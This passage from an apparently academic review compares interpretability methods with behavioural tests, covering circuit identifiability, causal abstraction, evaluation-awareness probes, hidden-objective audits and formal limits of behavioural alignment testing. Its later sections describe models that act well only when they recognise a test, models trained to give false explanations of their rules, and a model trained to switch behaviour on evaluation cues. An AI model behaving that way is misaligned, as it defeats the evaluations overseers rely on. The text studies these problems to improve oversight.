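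Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks handle all such groups much as they do the clock. The network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers that can describe a rotation or reflection. It multiplies the two matrices and outputs the rearrangement whose matrix matches the product. Networks trained from different random starting weights learned different sets of matrices, but Chughtai and colleagues regarded all the networks as using one family of circuits.

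Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and proposed a different algorithm. On their account, neurons track simple facts about where a card goes. If the first rearrangement puts the queen third and the second moves the third card to the top, the queen ends up on top. With enough facts like this, the network can identify the answer without multiplying matrices. All the rearrangements that share such a fact form what mathematicians call a coset.

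Everybody agreed that the networks got the answers right, but there was a dispute about the steps they took. It was hard to settle because some of the patterns taken as evidence of matrix multiplication would also appear in a network that tracked cosets.

In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues proposed a more complete account that combined elements of both earlier ones. They tested it by turning it into a mathematical proof that a given network must reach at least a certain accuracy. For networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, checking all 14,400 pairs gives the accuracy directly, so a proof is informative only if it takes less work, which requires using structure in the weights. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of these networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the two earlier accounts alone.

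This episode fits the idealisation view well, because two seemingly rival accounts had each captured part of the structure. It is awkward for operationists, since Wu and colleagues treated both accounts as being about the same networks. The dispute isn't completely settled, because for more than half the networks the proof didn't guarantee 95% accuracy. Either those networks work somewhat differently or the combined account still leaves something out.

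### Counting the explanations of one small network

Better evidence can't settle every dispute of this kind if several explanations pass every test researchers use. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value, and Méloux and colleagues asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense.

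Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", outputting 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute this. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

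| A | B | A or B | Not both | A only | B only | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ.

Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies for finding out how the network produces its behaviour. The first, which they call "where-then-what", is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right output every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were about 536 such interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

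In the second strategy, "what-then-where", researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for places that behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

The number of candidate explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers were enlarged from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

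Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as rivals even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so many of the rivals they counted may be similar. The task also has only four basic inputs, which leaves few chances for a wrong explanation to fail. The number of explanations fell when one network had to compute several logical operations at once, at least up to four operations, so networks that do many things might be less ambiguous. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, though those layers are tiny.

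The result is a problem for the view that each behaviour of a network has one true circuit. Pluralists about decompositions never expected a single circuit, but they usually justify different decompositions by their different purposes, and here thousands of explanations serve the same purpose equally well by the usual standards. The hidden-property view has a related problem, because a neuron is a poor measure of a hidden property if the same activations can be read as either "A or B" or "A only".

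### When an algorithm matches a network

The search for places that match an algorithm relies on an idea called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some mapping $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states and preserves cause and effect. If $N$ is a step of the network, $A$ is the corresponding step of the algorithm, and $h$ is the network's state beforehand, the requirement is

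$$\tau(N(h)) = A(\tau(h))$$

Running the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then running the algorithm, even when somebody intervenes.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain neuron stands for "A or B" in the first algorithm. With inputs 1 and 0, the network outputs 1. The researcher runs it again on those inputs, but replaces the neuron's activation with the one it has when both inputs are 0. In the algorithm, changing "A or B" from 1 to 0 changes the output to 0, so if the researcher is right, the network should also output 0. Researchers call this test an interchange intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. All 159 matches above scored 100%.

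This test is stricter than comparing outputs, but how strict depends on which mappings researchers allow. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction becomes trivial if researchers allow any mapping. Any network then counts as implementing any algorithm, under assumptions that Sun and Toneva call mild.

The reason is that a sufficiently complicated mapping can work out which input the network received, as long as different inputs produce different activations. It can then look up the value that the algorithm should have at that point, much as Block's machine looks up its replies. The mapping then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect interchange accuracy on the task about Mary and John for language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

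Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones. But they then have to assume that the network stores the relevant information in a similarly simple form, and a match may fail simply because it doesn't. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. Current interchange tests don't require that.

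This could partly support an operationist's view, because the verdict depends partly on which mappings a researcher's procedure allows. But a procedure that finds the Mary-and-John algorithm in a random network has failed the same kind of control as the probe that separated positive film reviews from negative ones in an untrained BERT.

### Many circuits that work alike

Researchers can find two circuits for a behaviour that has only one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models copy rare words and common words in different ways. The model reads five unrelated words, then a sixth, then ten more, and then the first five again. It should then predict the sixth, and this rule is the same whichever words appear.

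The study used five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, it ran the automated circuit search ACDC on words from each of four frequency bands and on a mixture of the bands. It ran the search three times per condition, with new words each time, and so obtained 75 circuits.

The search for circuits was unstable. In the largest model, when two circuits were found for the same band, on average only 38.5% of the connections in either circuit were in both. This instability weakens the evidence that the circuits were specialised, which was that circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model, and that circuits for the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits for different bands.

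To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared under all five conditions, added those that appeared under only one, and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the kind of words used to find the added connections, and by 73 points on other kinds. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words.

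They also swapped activations between runs whose words came from different frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two runs used words from the same band.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the network had to copy a token from the prompt. Under the other, it had to look up the final query in a memorised table and ignore the rest of the prompt, like a very small version of Block's machine. Ablations confirmed that in six networks copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers depended on MLPs. The researchers then applied the same circuit search and tests to those six.

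| | Common and rare words | Copying and memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of circuits for the same condition | 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model | 0.79 |
| Average overlap of circuits for different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model | 0.21 |
| Benefit of condition-specific connections elsewhere, compared with the benefit on their own condition | 81% to 97% | −6% |

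Connections for copying did not help with memorised answers, and vice versa, so the method can detect two mechanisms when they are clearly separate.

This is good evidence that the circuits for rare and common words are samples from a larger set of circuits that do the same job, but the title slightly overstates the results. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on only 78% to 93% of examples, so they are interchangeable on average but not on every sentence. Makou and colleagues also say that their evidence doesn't show whether a model contains several independent routes to the same answer. Word frequency does have one effect inside the models, which reach their final answer at a later layer when the word is rare.

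Their findings partly answer Méloux and colleagues. If many circuits are just different selections from one redundant mechanism, finding many of them doesn't undermine the view that circuits explain behaviour. Researchers can run the search several times and keep the connections that recur. In the four larger models, connections found under at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the strictly shared core and the full circuits. But Méloux and colleagues also found competing interpretations of a single circuit, and researchers can't choose between those by repeating the search.

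### Comparing two networks without explaining either

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks share a mechanism without first describing that mechanism. They count two explanations as equivalent, however different they look, if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every network that implements an explanation, so Sun and Toneva use samples. They alter components of a network that play no part in the task, which gives a variant that should work in the same way. Then they compare the original network's activations with those of its variant and those of a second network. If the original is about as similar to the second network as to its own variant, that suggests a common mechanism. If it is always more similar to its own variant, the mechanisms are probably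 different. They repeat this in both directions to get a score called congruity, which is 1 when the comparisons split evenly and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variants.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose workings they knew. The task was to say whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 different networks, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score can show degrees of similarity.

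They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task about Mary and John. Other researchers had already traced different circuits in the two families. Average congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, but between them it was 0.13. Language models can therefore share the preference for the unrepeated name without sharing the mechanism that Wang and colleagues found. Within the Pythia family, though, the mechanism seems to be much the same in models of very different sizes, so an explanation of a small model might also apply to a large one.

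The method requires researchers to know which components don't matter before they can make variants, and they learn this from circuit searches like the ones that gave Makou and colleagues unstable results. Two of the Pythia models were more congruent with GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. They prove that similar activations and equivalent explanations constrain each other, but these constraints weaken as the explanations leave out more detail, so similar activations may be weak evidence that two networks share a very abstract explanation.

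Still, anyone who holds that circuits explain behaviour needs a way to check whether an explanation of one network also applies to another, and the results provide one. They also count against operationism, since tests can support a claim of "the same mechanism" in some cases and undermine it in others.

### Who decides when two mechanisms are one

The four sorting programs, with an average congruity of 0.43, could count as one mechanism or as four. Carl Craver discussed this kind of choice in a 2009 paper on mechanisms and natural kinds. Many philosophers hope to use mechanisms to decide how to classify things. On this view, doctors should split a disease if they discover it has two mechanisms, and lump two diseases together if they turn out to have the same one.

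Craver objects that this rule works only if scientists can already tell when two mechanisms are of the same kind. The answer depends on the level of detail, since no two mechanisms are the same if described in enough detail, and a great many are if described vaguely enough. Craver argues that people's interests and conventions help determine both the level of detail they choose and where they draw the boundary between one mechanism and another.

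Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one mechanism or two depends on how detailed the description is. Both put the numbers on a circle and find the angle of their sum, but the Clock multiplies and the Pizza averages. *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) proposes making such comparisons explicit by giving every circuit a formal signature. The signature describes what the components do, and also the architecture in terms that don't depend on the model's size. This would make it clear what researchers are comparing, but ignoring size is itself a choice about which circuits to group together.

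On the hidden-property view, the choice of definition affects what a construct covers. Suppose two models give the same false answers, but one retrieves the correct fact and suppresses it, while the other never retrieves it. A researcher who defines deception by the answers will classify the two models the same way, while one who defines it by the process will classify them differently. The two researchers would then need different evidence to validate a probe for deception.

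How finely to divide mechanisms is partly a matter of convention, but whether a network multiplies or averages is a fact about the network. Researchers can also choose the level of detail according to what they need to predict. Someone forecasting the accuracy of two networks that both add perfectly doesn't need to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. An engineer who wants to know which sums a small disturbance would upset should distinguish them, because in the Pizza, but not the Clock, the right answer's lead over other answers shrinks as the numbers move apart on the circle.

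## Whether the two methods agree about the same named property

If a probe for deception gives high readings throughout a conversation in which careful graders find nothing dishonest, the probe or the graders may be wrong. The network may instead represent a lie that it never tells, or the probe and the graders may measure different properties, both of which people call deception.

The idea of an unexpressed property relies on a distinction between competence, what someone can do, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Linguists introduced the distinction to describe speakers who know a rule of grammar but break it when tired or distracted. Chaz Firestone applied it in 2020 to comparisons between people and machines. A language model may be able to answer a question but still fail a test because it handles the required answer format badly.

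This explanation is easy to abuse because a researcher can blame any failed test on performance. Each of the three explanations needs support from a further observation.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement is wrong | It fails on cases with known answers, or changes with something irrelevant such as layout | Both measurements pass these checks |
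| The network has the property but doesn't express it | The expected behaviour appears once researchers remove an obstacle or strengthen the internal state | The behaviour never appears, even under conditions that should bring it out |
| One name covers two properties | Each measurement reliably predicts something that the other doesn't | The measurements come to agree as researchers improve them |

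### Asking models whether they are in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its scores will make it look safer than it is. Several researchers have measured evaluation awareness in the same models through both their behaviour and their internals, so it is a good case for comparing the three explanations.

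Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models using 400 prompts from an existing dataset, half typical of evaluations and half typical of deployment (ordinary use). For the behavioural measurement, Manek showed each model a prompt and asked whether it came from evaluation or deployment. For the internal measurement, Manek used 203 other pairs of prompts to build a probe at every layer. Each probe is the direction found by subtracting the average activation for deployment examples from the average for evaluation examples. A prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction, averaged over its tokens.

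The table gives each probe's AUROC at the layer where it did best. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the accuracy of the model's own answers, where chance is also 0.5.

| Model | Probe (AUROC) | Model's own answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.560 |
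| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.515 |

Llama 1B has the strongest probe result, but its answers are no better than guesses. Gemma 27B also answers at chance, but its probe result is the weakest of the 11, so its two results roughly agree. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the two results is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with so few models.

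Llama 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts, so these results don't establish that it can recognise tests but doesn't say so. Manek left the other 160 prompts out of the calculation. Had the model answered them too, its accuracy could have been anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Manek thinks the model has trouble following instructions or keeping to the answer format. Manek also tried only one wording of the question, and another might have produced better answers.

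The two columns also report different measures of success. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts, whereas accuracy also depends on the model's threshold for choosing between its two answers. Suppose a model's logit for "evaluation" exceeds its logit for "deployment" by 4 on every evaluation prompt and by 2 on every deployment prompt. The model will always answer "evaluation" and score 50% on a balanced set of prompts, although the difference between its logits separates the two kinds perfectly. A fairer behavioural test would calculate an AUROC from that difference. If the result were close to the probe's AUROC, the apparent disagreement would be due to the scoring.

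### What the probe responds to

A probe can separate two sets of prompts without measuring evaluation awareness, because the sets may differ in other ways. The best probe for Qwen 14B is at a relative depth of 0.021, which is the first layer in a network with 48 layers. Manek's probes read the residual stream before a layer's attention heads act. At the first layer, each activation is therefore the network's stored vector for one token, and a prompt's average score depends on which tokens it contains but not on their order. A difference in vocabulary between the two sets is a simpler explanation for the Qwen 14B result than Manek's suggestion that large models may represent a prompt's context more abstractly and so make it available earlier.

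Layout is another possibility, since benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions and users rarely do. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used four kinds of prompt to separate layout from context in Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and users' messages, as in earlier studies, and a second probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as evaluation.

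| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently detects layout. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone, without changing the layout, had almost no effect on it.

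The second probe looks much better, but it may have learned a different shortcut. Both kinds of deployment prompt came from the same collection of users' messages, so the probe could recognise them by subject matter, whatever their layout. The prompts used to test this probe also came from the same four sources as its training prompts. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation.

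Whether that last result is a failure depends on the question being asked. Those 920 prompts come from tests, but they look like harmful requests that a real user might send. A user can also paste a benchmark question into an ordinary chat. The text of a prompt may not reveal whether somebody is testing the model, because that is a fact about the situation. A probe on the activations for that text can detect only signs of a test, and researchers have to say which signs they mean.

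The models' own answers also depend on layout. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models to classify ordinary chat transcripts and Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts. A probe and a model's answers could therefore agree only because both respond to layout.

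Rewording can also affect the two measurements differently. When Nayan and colleagues rewrote a set of prompts, Gemma 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the rewriting destroyed the model's answer but not its internal representation. But 33.8% is well below chance, so unless many of the answers were unusable, the model was still telling the two kinds of prompt apart to some extent and mislabelling them.

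### Several properties called evaluation awareness

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across more than 30 models, including how well a model classified transcripts, how well a probe separated prompts, and how much the framing of a harmful request affected the model's compliance. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was statistically significant. Models that were better at classifying transcripts were less affected by framing (−0.79), and model size did not explain this. The correlation between transcript classification and the probe's results was −0.11.

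A comparison across models could miss a relationship that holds within each of them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the two kinds of measurement prompt by prompt in six models. A separate language model graded each response from 0 to 3 for signs that the model thought it was being tested. The absolute correlation between these grades and the probe's readings stayed below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, the strongest correlation was no stronger than one obtained with a random direction.

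These low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. At least 93.9% of each model's responses got a grade of 0, and all 1,000 prompts came from one honesty benchmark, so neither measurement could vary much. Even two accurate measurements of the same property correlate weakly when that property barely varies.

Heidari and colleagues also steered some of the models by adding the probe's direction to their activations as they wrote. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised the average grade by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model. The direction can therefore influence what models write about tests, as one would expect if they had an internal property that they rarely express. But the strongest pushes were as large as the average activation, and Qwen3 32B sometimes returned nothing. Under the matching condition that Craver and colleagues set for experiments on mechanisms, interventions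 this strong provide little evidence about how a model normally works.

Nayan and colleagues' steering results are harder to reconcile with the direction's label. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards "evaluation" made it comply with more harmful requests, and steering it towards "deployment" made it comply with fewer. Random directions had neither effect. But telling 35 models in the prompt that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance by 4.8 percentage points. Steering along the direction clearly affects behaviour, but it doesn't seem to work like telling a model about a grader.

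Some of the disagreement about evaluation awareness is probably measurement error, because the probes pick up layout and the questions are awkward for small models. But better probes may not remove all of the disagreement. A model could recognise the style of a benchmark without mentioning it, and it could refuse more when told about a grader without recognising the style. These are separate capacities, and a single score for "evaluation awareness" would not show which of them a model has.

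### Boards, maps and truth

A world model is a network's internal representation of the situation its inputs describe. In the standard example, researchers could read and edit an Othello-playing network's representation of the board. Friedman and Duede point out that such readings depend heavily on the researcher's choice of concepts. Probes gave very different results when researchers labelled pieces by colour than when they labelled them as the current player's or the opponent's.

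As a simplified example, suppose an activation is +1 when a square holds a piece belonging to the player about to move, and −1 when it holds the opponent's. On Black's turn, +1 means a black piece, and on White's turn it means a white one. A probe that always reads +1 as black will be right only about half the time over a whole game, even though the network is tracking the square perfectly. The probe's failure would not show that the network has no representation of the board.

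Behavioural tests can look for a world model in another way. Two different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a network with an accurate board should then allow the same next moves. Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed sequence-based tests of this kind in 2024. A network could do well with a probe and badly on such a test without any contradiction. If a probe reads each of the 64 squares correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads the whole board correctly only about half the time:

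$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

Editing one piece and getting suitable moves also checks only part of the board.

Researchers can use the two methods together to find the source of a failure. If a network allows different moves after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, they can probe its representation of the board after each one. If the probe finds two different boards, the network has probably lost track of the position. If it finds the same correct board both times, the network seems to have the right representation but fail to use it, which would be a failure of performance rather than competence.

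Probes for truth have had problems similar to those with Othello. Friedman and Duede describe a classifier that had learned to recognise true statements from affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones. Later work by Bürger and colleagues found two relevant directions in activation space. One tracks truth in general, and the other also depends on whether the sentence is negated. With invented values of +1 and −1, the pattern would look like this:

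| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe that read the sum would be perfect on affirmative sentences and useless on negated ones. Researchers discovered this problem by testing more varied sentences, without gaining more access to the network. Even the general direction might track something that usually coincides with truth, such as being widely believed by experts, a possibility Friedman and Duede mention.

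### Rules that researchers plant in a network

Disagreements between the methods are easier to judge when the right answer is known, so some researchers train a property into a network and then test which methods detect it. One practical reason to do this is to study audits for hidden objectives, as researchers at Anthropic did in 2025. Auditors have to find out whether a model that seems helpful is pursuing an objective that its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal.

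An audit that uses internal methods can succeed for reasons other than those methods, such as the auditors asking good questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark that controls for this. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten stated facts. Each version followed its own randomly chosen rule based on one to four of the facts. A third of the versions also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give a false explanation that cited entirely different facts.

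A language model acted as the investigator. It always saw ten random cases and the trained model's decisions on them. In some conditions, it also saw how the trained model continued the words "yes, because" or "no, because", or the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. The investigator wrote a rule, which a second language model used to predict the trained model's decisions in 90 other cases. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions, with 90% intervals of roughly ±2 percentage points.

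| Added to the ten cases | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Gradients measure how much the decision would change if the representation of a fact changed slightly. Relevance patching is a related way to estimate how much each fact contributed. Only these two methods improved the predictions in all three groups. When the models' own explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well. Circuit tracing, the method that produced the graphs of Haiku's addition, did not reliably improve the predictions.

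Relevance patching had a larger advantage when Zhong and colleagues scored the investigator on naming the right facts and avoiding the wrong ones. Without explanations, the investigator scored 78.4% on this measure with relevance patching and 61.6% with the cases alone. It often identified which facts mattered but not the exact thresholds, such as how high a risk estimate had to be.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. The logit lens translates intermediate activations into words. Which fact was being read explained about 47% of the variation in its readings, while whether the model's rule used that fact explained only about 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were about 3% and 56%. The logit lens therefore mostly showed what the network represented, while relevance patching showed what affected the decision. A probe that detects unused information has the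 same weakness as the logit lens.

A tester who could choose the cases could also find the important facts from outside, by changing one fact at a time and seeing when the decision changed. Pando allows only ten random cases, so the internal methods save queries. Good prior knowledge about the form of a rule can help as much as access to the weights. An ordinary statistical method that saw the same ten cases and correctly assumed that the rule was a decision tree reached 78.5% for models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching.

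A planted property can show that a method works in at least one case, but it is harder to draw conclusions about natural properties. Zhong and colleagues argue that real audits must be at least as difficult as theirs, which used simple rules based on clearly labelled facts. That seems likely for most methods, but the benchmark may be unusually hard for the kind of sparse autoencoders it used. These came from a public collection made for the original Gemma 2, and the researchers added the rules afterwards by fine-tuning. A rule learned during the network's original training might have had its own features in that collection.

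### What finite tests leave open

Pando checks the investigator's rule on cases of the same kind as those the investigator saw. The worry about evaluation awareness is that a model behaves differently in cases the tests never include. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns this worry into a formal argument about alignment, which is roughly whether a model follows the intended goals and rules.

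Suppose that under hypothesis θ a model behaves well everywhere, and under θ′ it behaves well in tests but not elsewhere. A test can contain only a finite set of exchanges. If the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in all of them, then every dataset *D* that the test could produce is equally probable under both:

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

No way of scoring the data can then favour one hypothesis over the other, however often the tester repeats the test.

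Mathematically, the result follows almost immediately from the assumption that the hypotheses agree on everything the test can contain. Its practical importance depends on whether a model like θ′ is realistic and whether better tests would detect it. Santos-Grueiro gives two examples.

The first is a simulation in which agents cross a grid containing lava and a bridge. In tests, blue guard rails always mark the bridge. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky short cut when there are few rails. Over 100,000 test runs, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, where the rails were present only half the time, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. A few tests without the rails would have revealed this difference, but more tests with them would not.

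For the second example, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama 3.2 3B to output "refuse" when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and "comply" when they mentioned deployment. The model did this perfectly with the original wording. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the instructions, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of cases and output "comply" in one of 1,440 deployment cases. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model that switches its behaviour, but this model was responding to particular phrases. A behavioural test, rewording the instructions, was enough to reveal that.

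Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use. Let *R* be the setting, with both settings equally likely, and let *Z* be everything the model can observe. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *R*) measures how much *Z* reveals about the setting, from 0 for nothing to about 0.69 for complete certainty. If *V* is the largest possible difference between the two settings in the probability of any type of action, then

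$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

If the cues carry 0.005 units of information, no type of action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in one setting than in the other. Testers can therefore reduce the risk without looking inside the model, by making tests harder to recognise. But the limit stops being useful at 0.5 units, where it allows any difference.

Santos-Grueiro argues that recording internal states as well as actions can separate the two hypotheses if, in some tested exchange, the hypotheses predict the same actions but different states. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current interpretability tools can guarantee a model's alignment.

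This condition is easy to meet and, by itself, proves little about alignment, because two harmless networks can also give the same answers with different internal states, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. Researchers would have to show that the internal difference leads to different behaviour outside the tests. They could look for a component that responds to signs that the model is being tested, and replace its activation on test prompts with its activation from ordinary use. If the model then stopped refusing harmful requests, the researchers would have evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use without deploying it. If it kept refusing, the evidence would be weaker, because another component might carry the same information, much as GPT-2 Small's backup heads take over when its Name Mover heads are disabled.

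A network's weights determine which hypothesis is true, but nobody can read the answer directly from billions of them. Interpretability would help if it could explain behaviour well enough to predict what the network will do on untried inputs.

### What the pattern means for the four views

The two methods are easiest to compare when researchers can define a property without mentioning either method, as in "there is a white piece on this square" or "this fact affects the decision". With the Othello network and in *Pando*, internal and behavioural evidence could support or correct each other. The view that both methods measure one hidden property fits those cases well, but it fits evaluation awareness poorly because researchers have not yet settled on which property both methods should measure.

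A probe and a model's answers can disagree even if circuits explain behaviour, because the probe may detect information that the network doesn't use and that is therefore not part of the mechanism. But "evaluation awareness" is too vague a phenomenon for a circuit to explain. Classifying a prompt, mentioning a test and refusing more often when told about a grader are different behaviours and may have different circuits. The steering experiments suggest where to start looking for these circuits, but they don't trace any of them.

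Operationists would have expected the low correlations between measures, but they would have more difficulty explaining Heidari and colleagues' steering experiment. In that experiment, a direction derived from 16 pairs of short prompts changed what models said about tests in response to quite different prompts, which would be a surprising coincidence if the probe and the grades defined unrelated concepts.

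On the idealisation view, a probe reduces whatever a network represents about tests to a position on one line, and a yes-or-no question reduces it to one word. Either simplification may be harmless for some purposes, but Devbunova's standard probe fails when the layout of the prompts changes. The view is consistent with all these studies' results, but partly because it requires so little agreement between the two methods.
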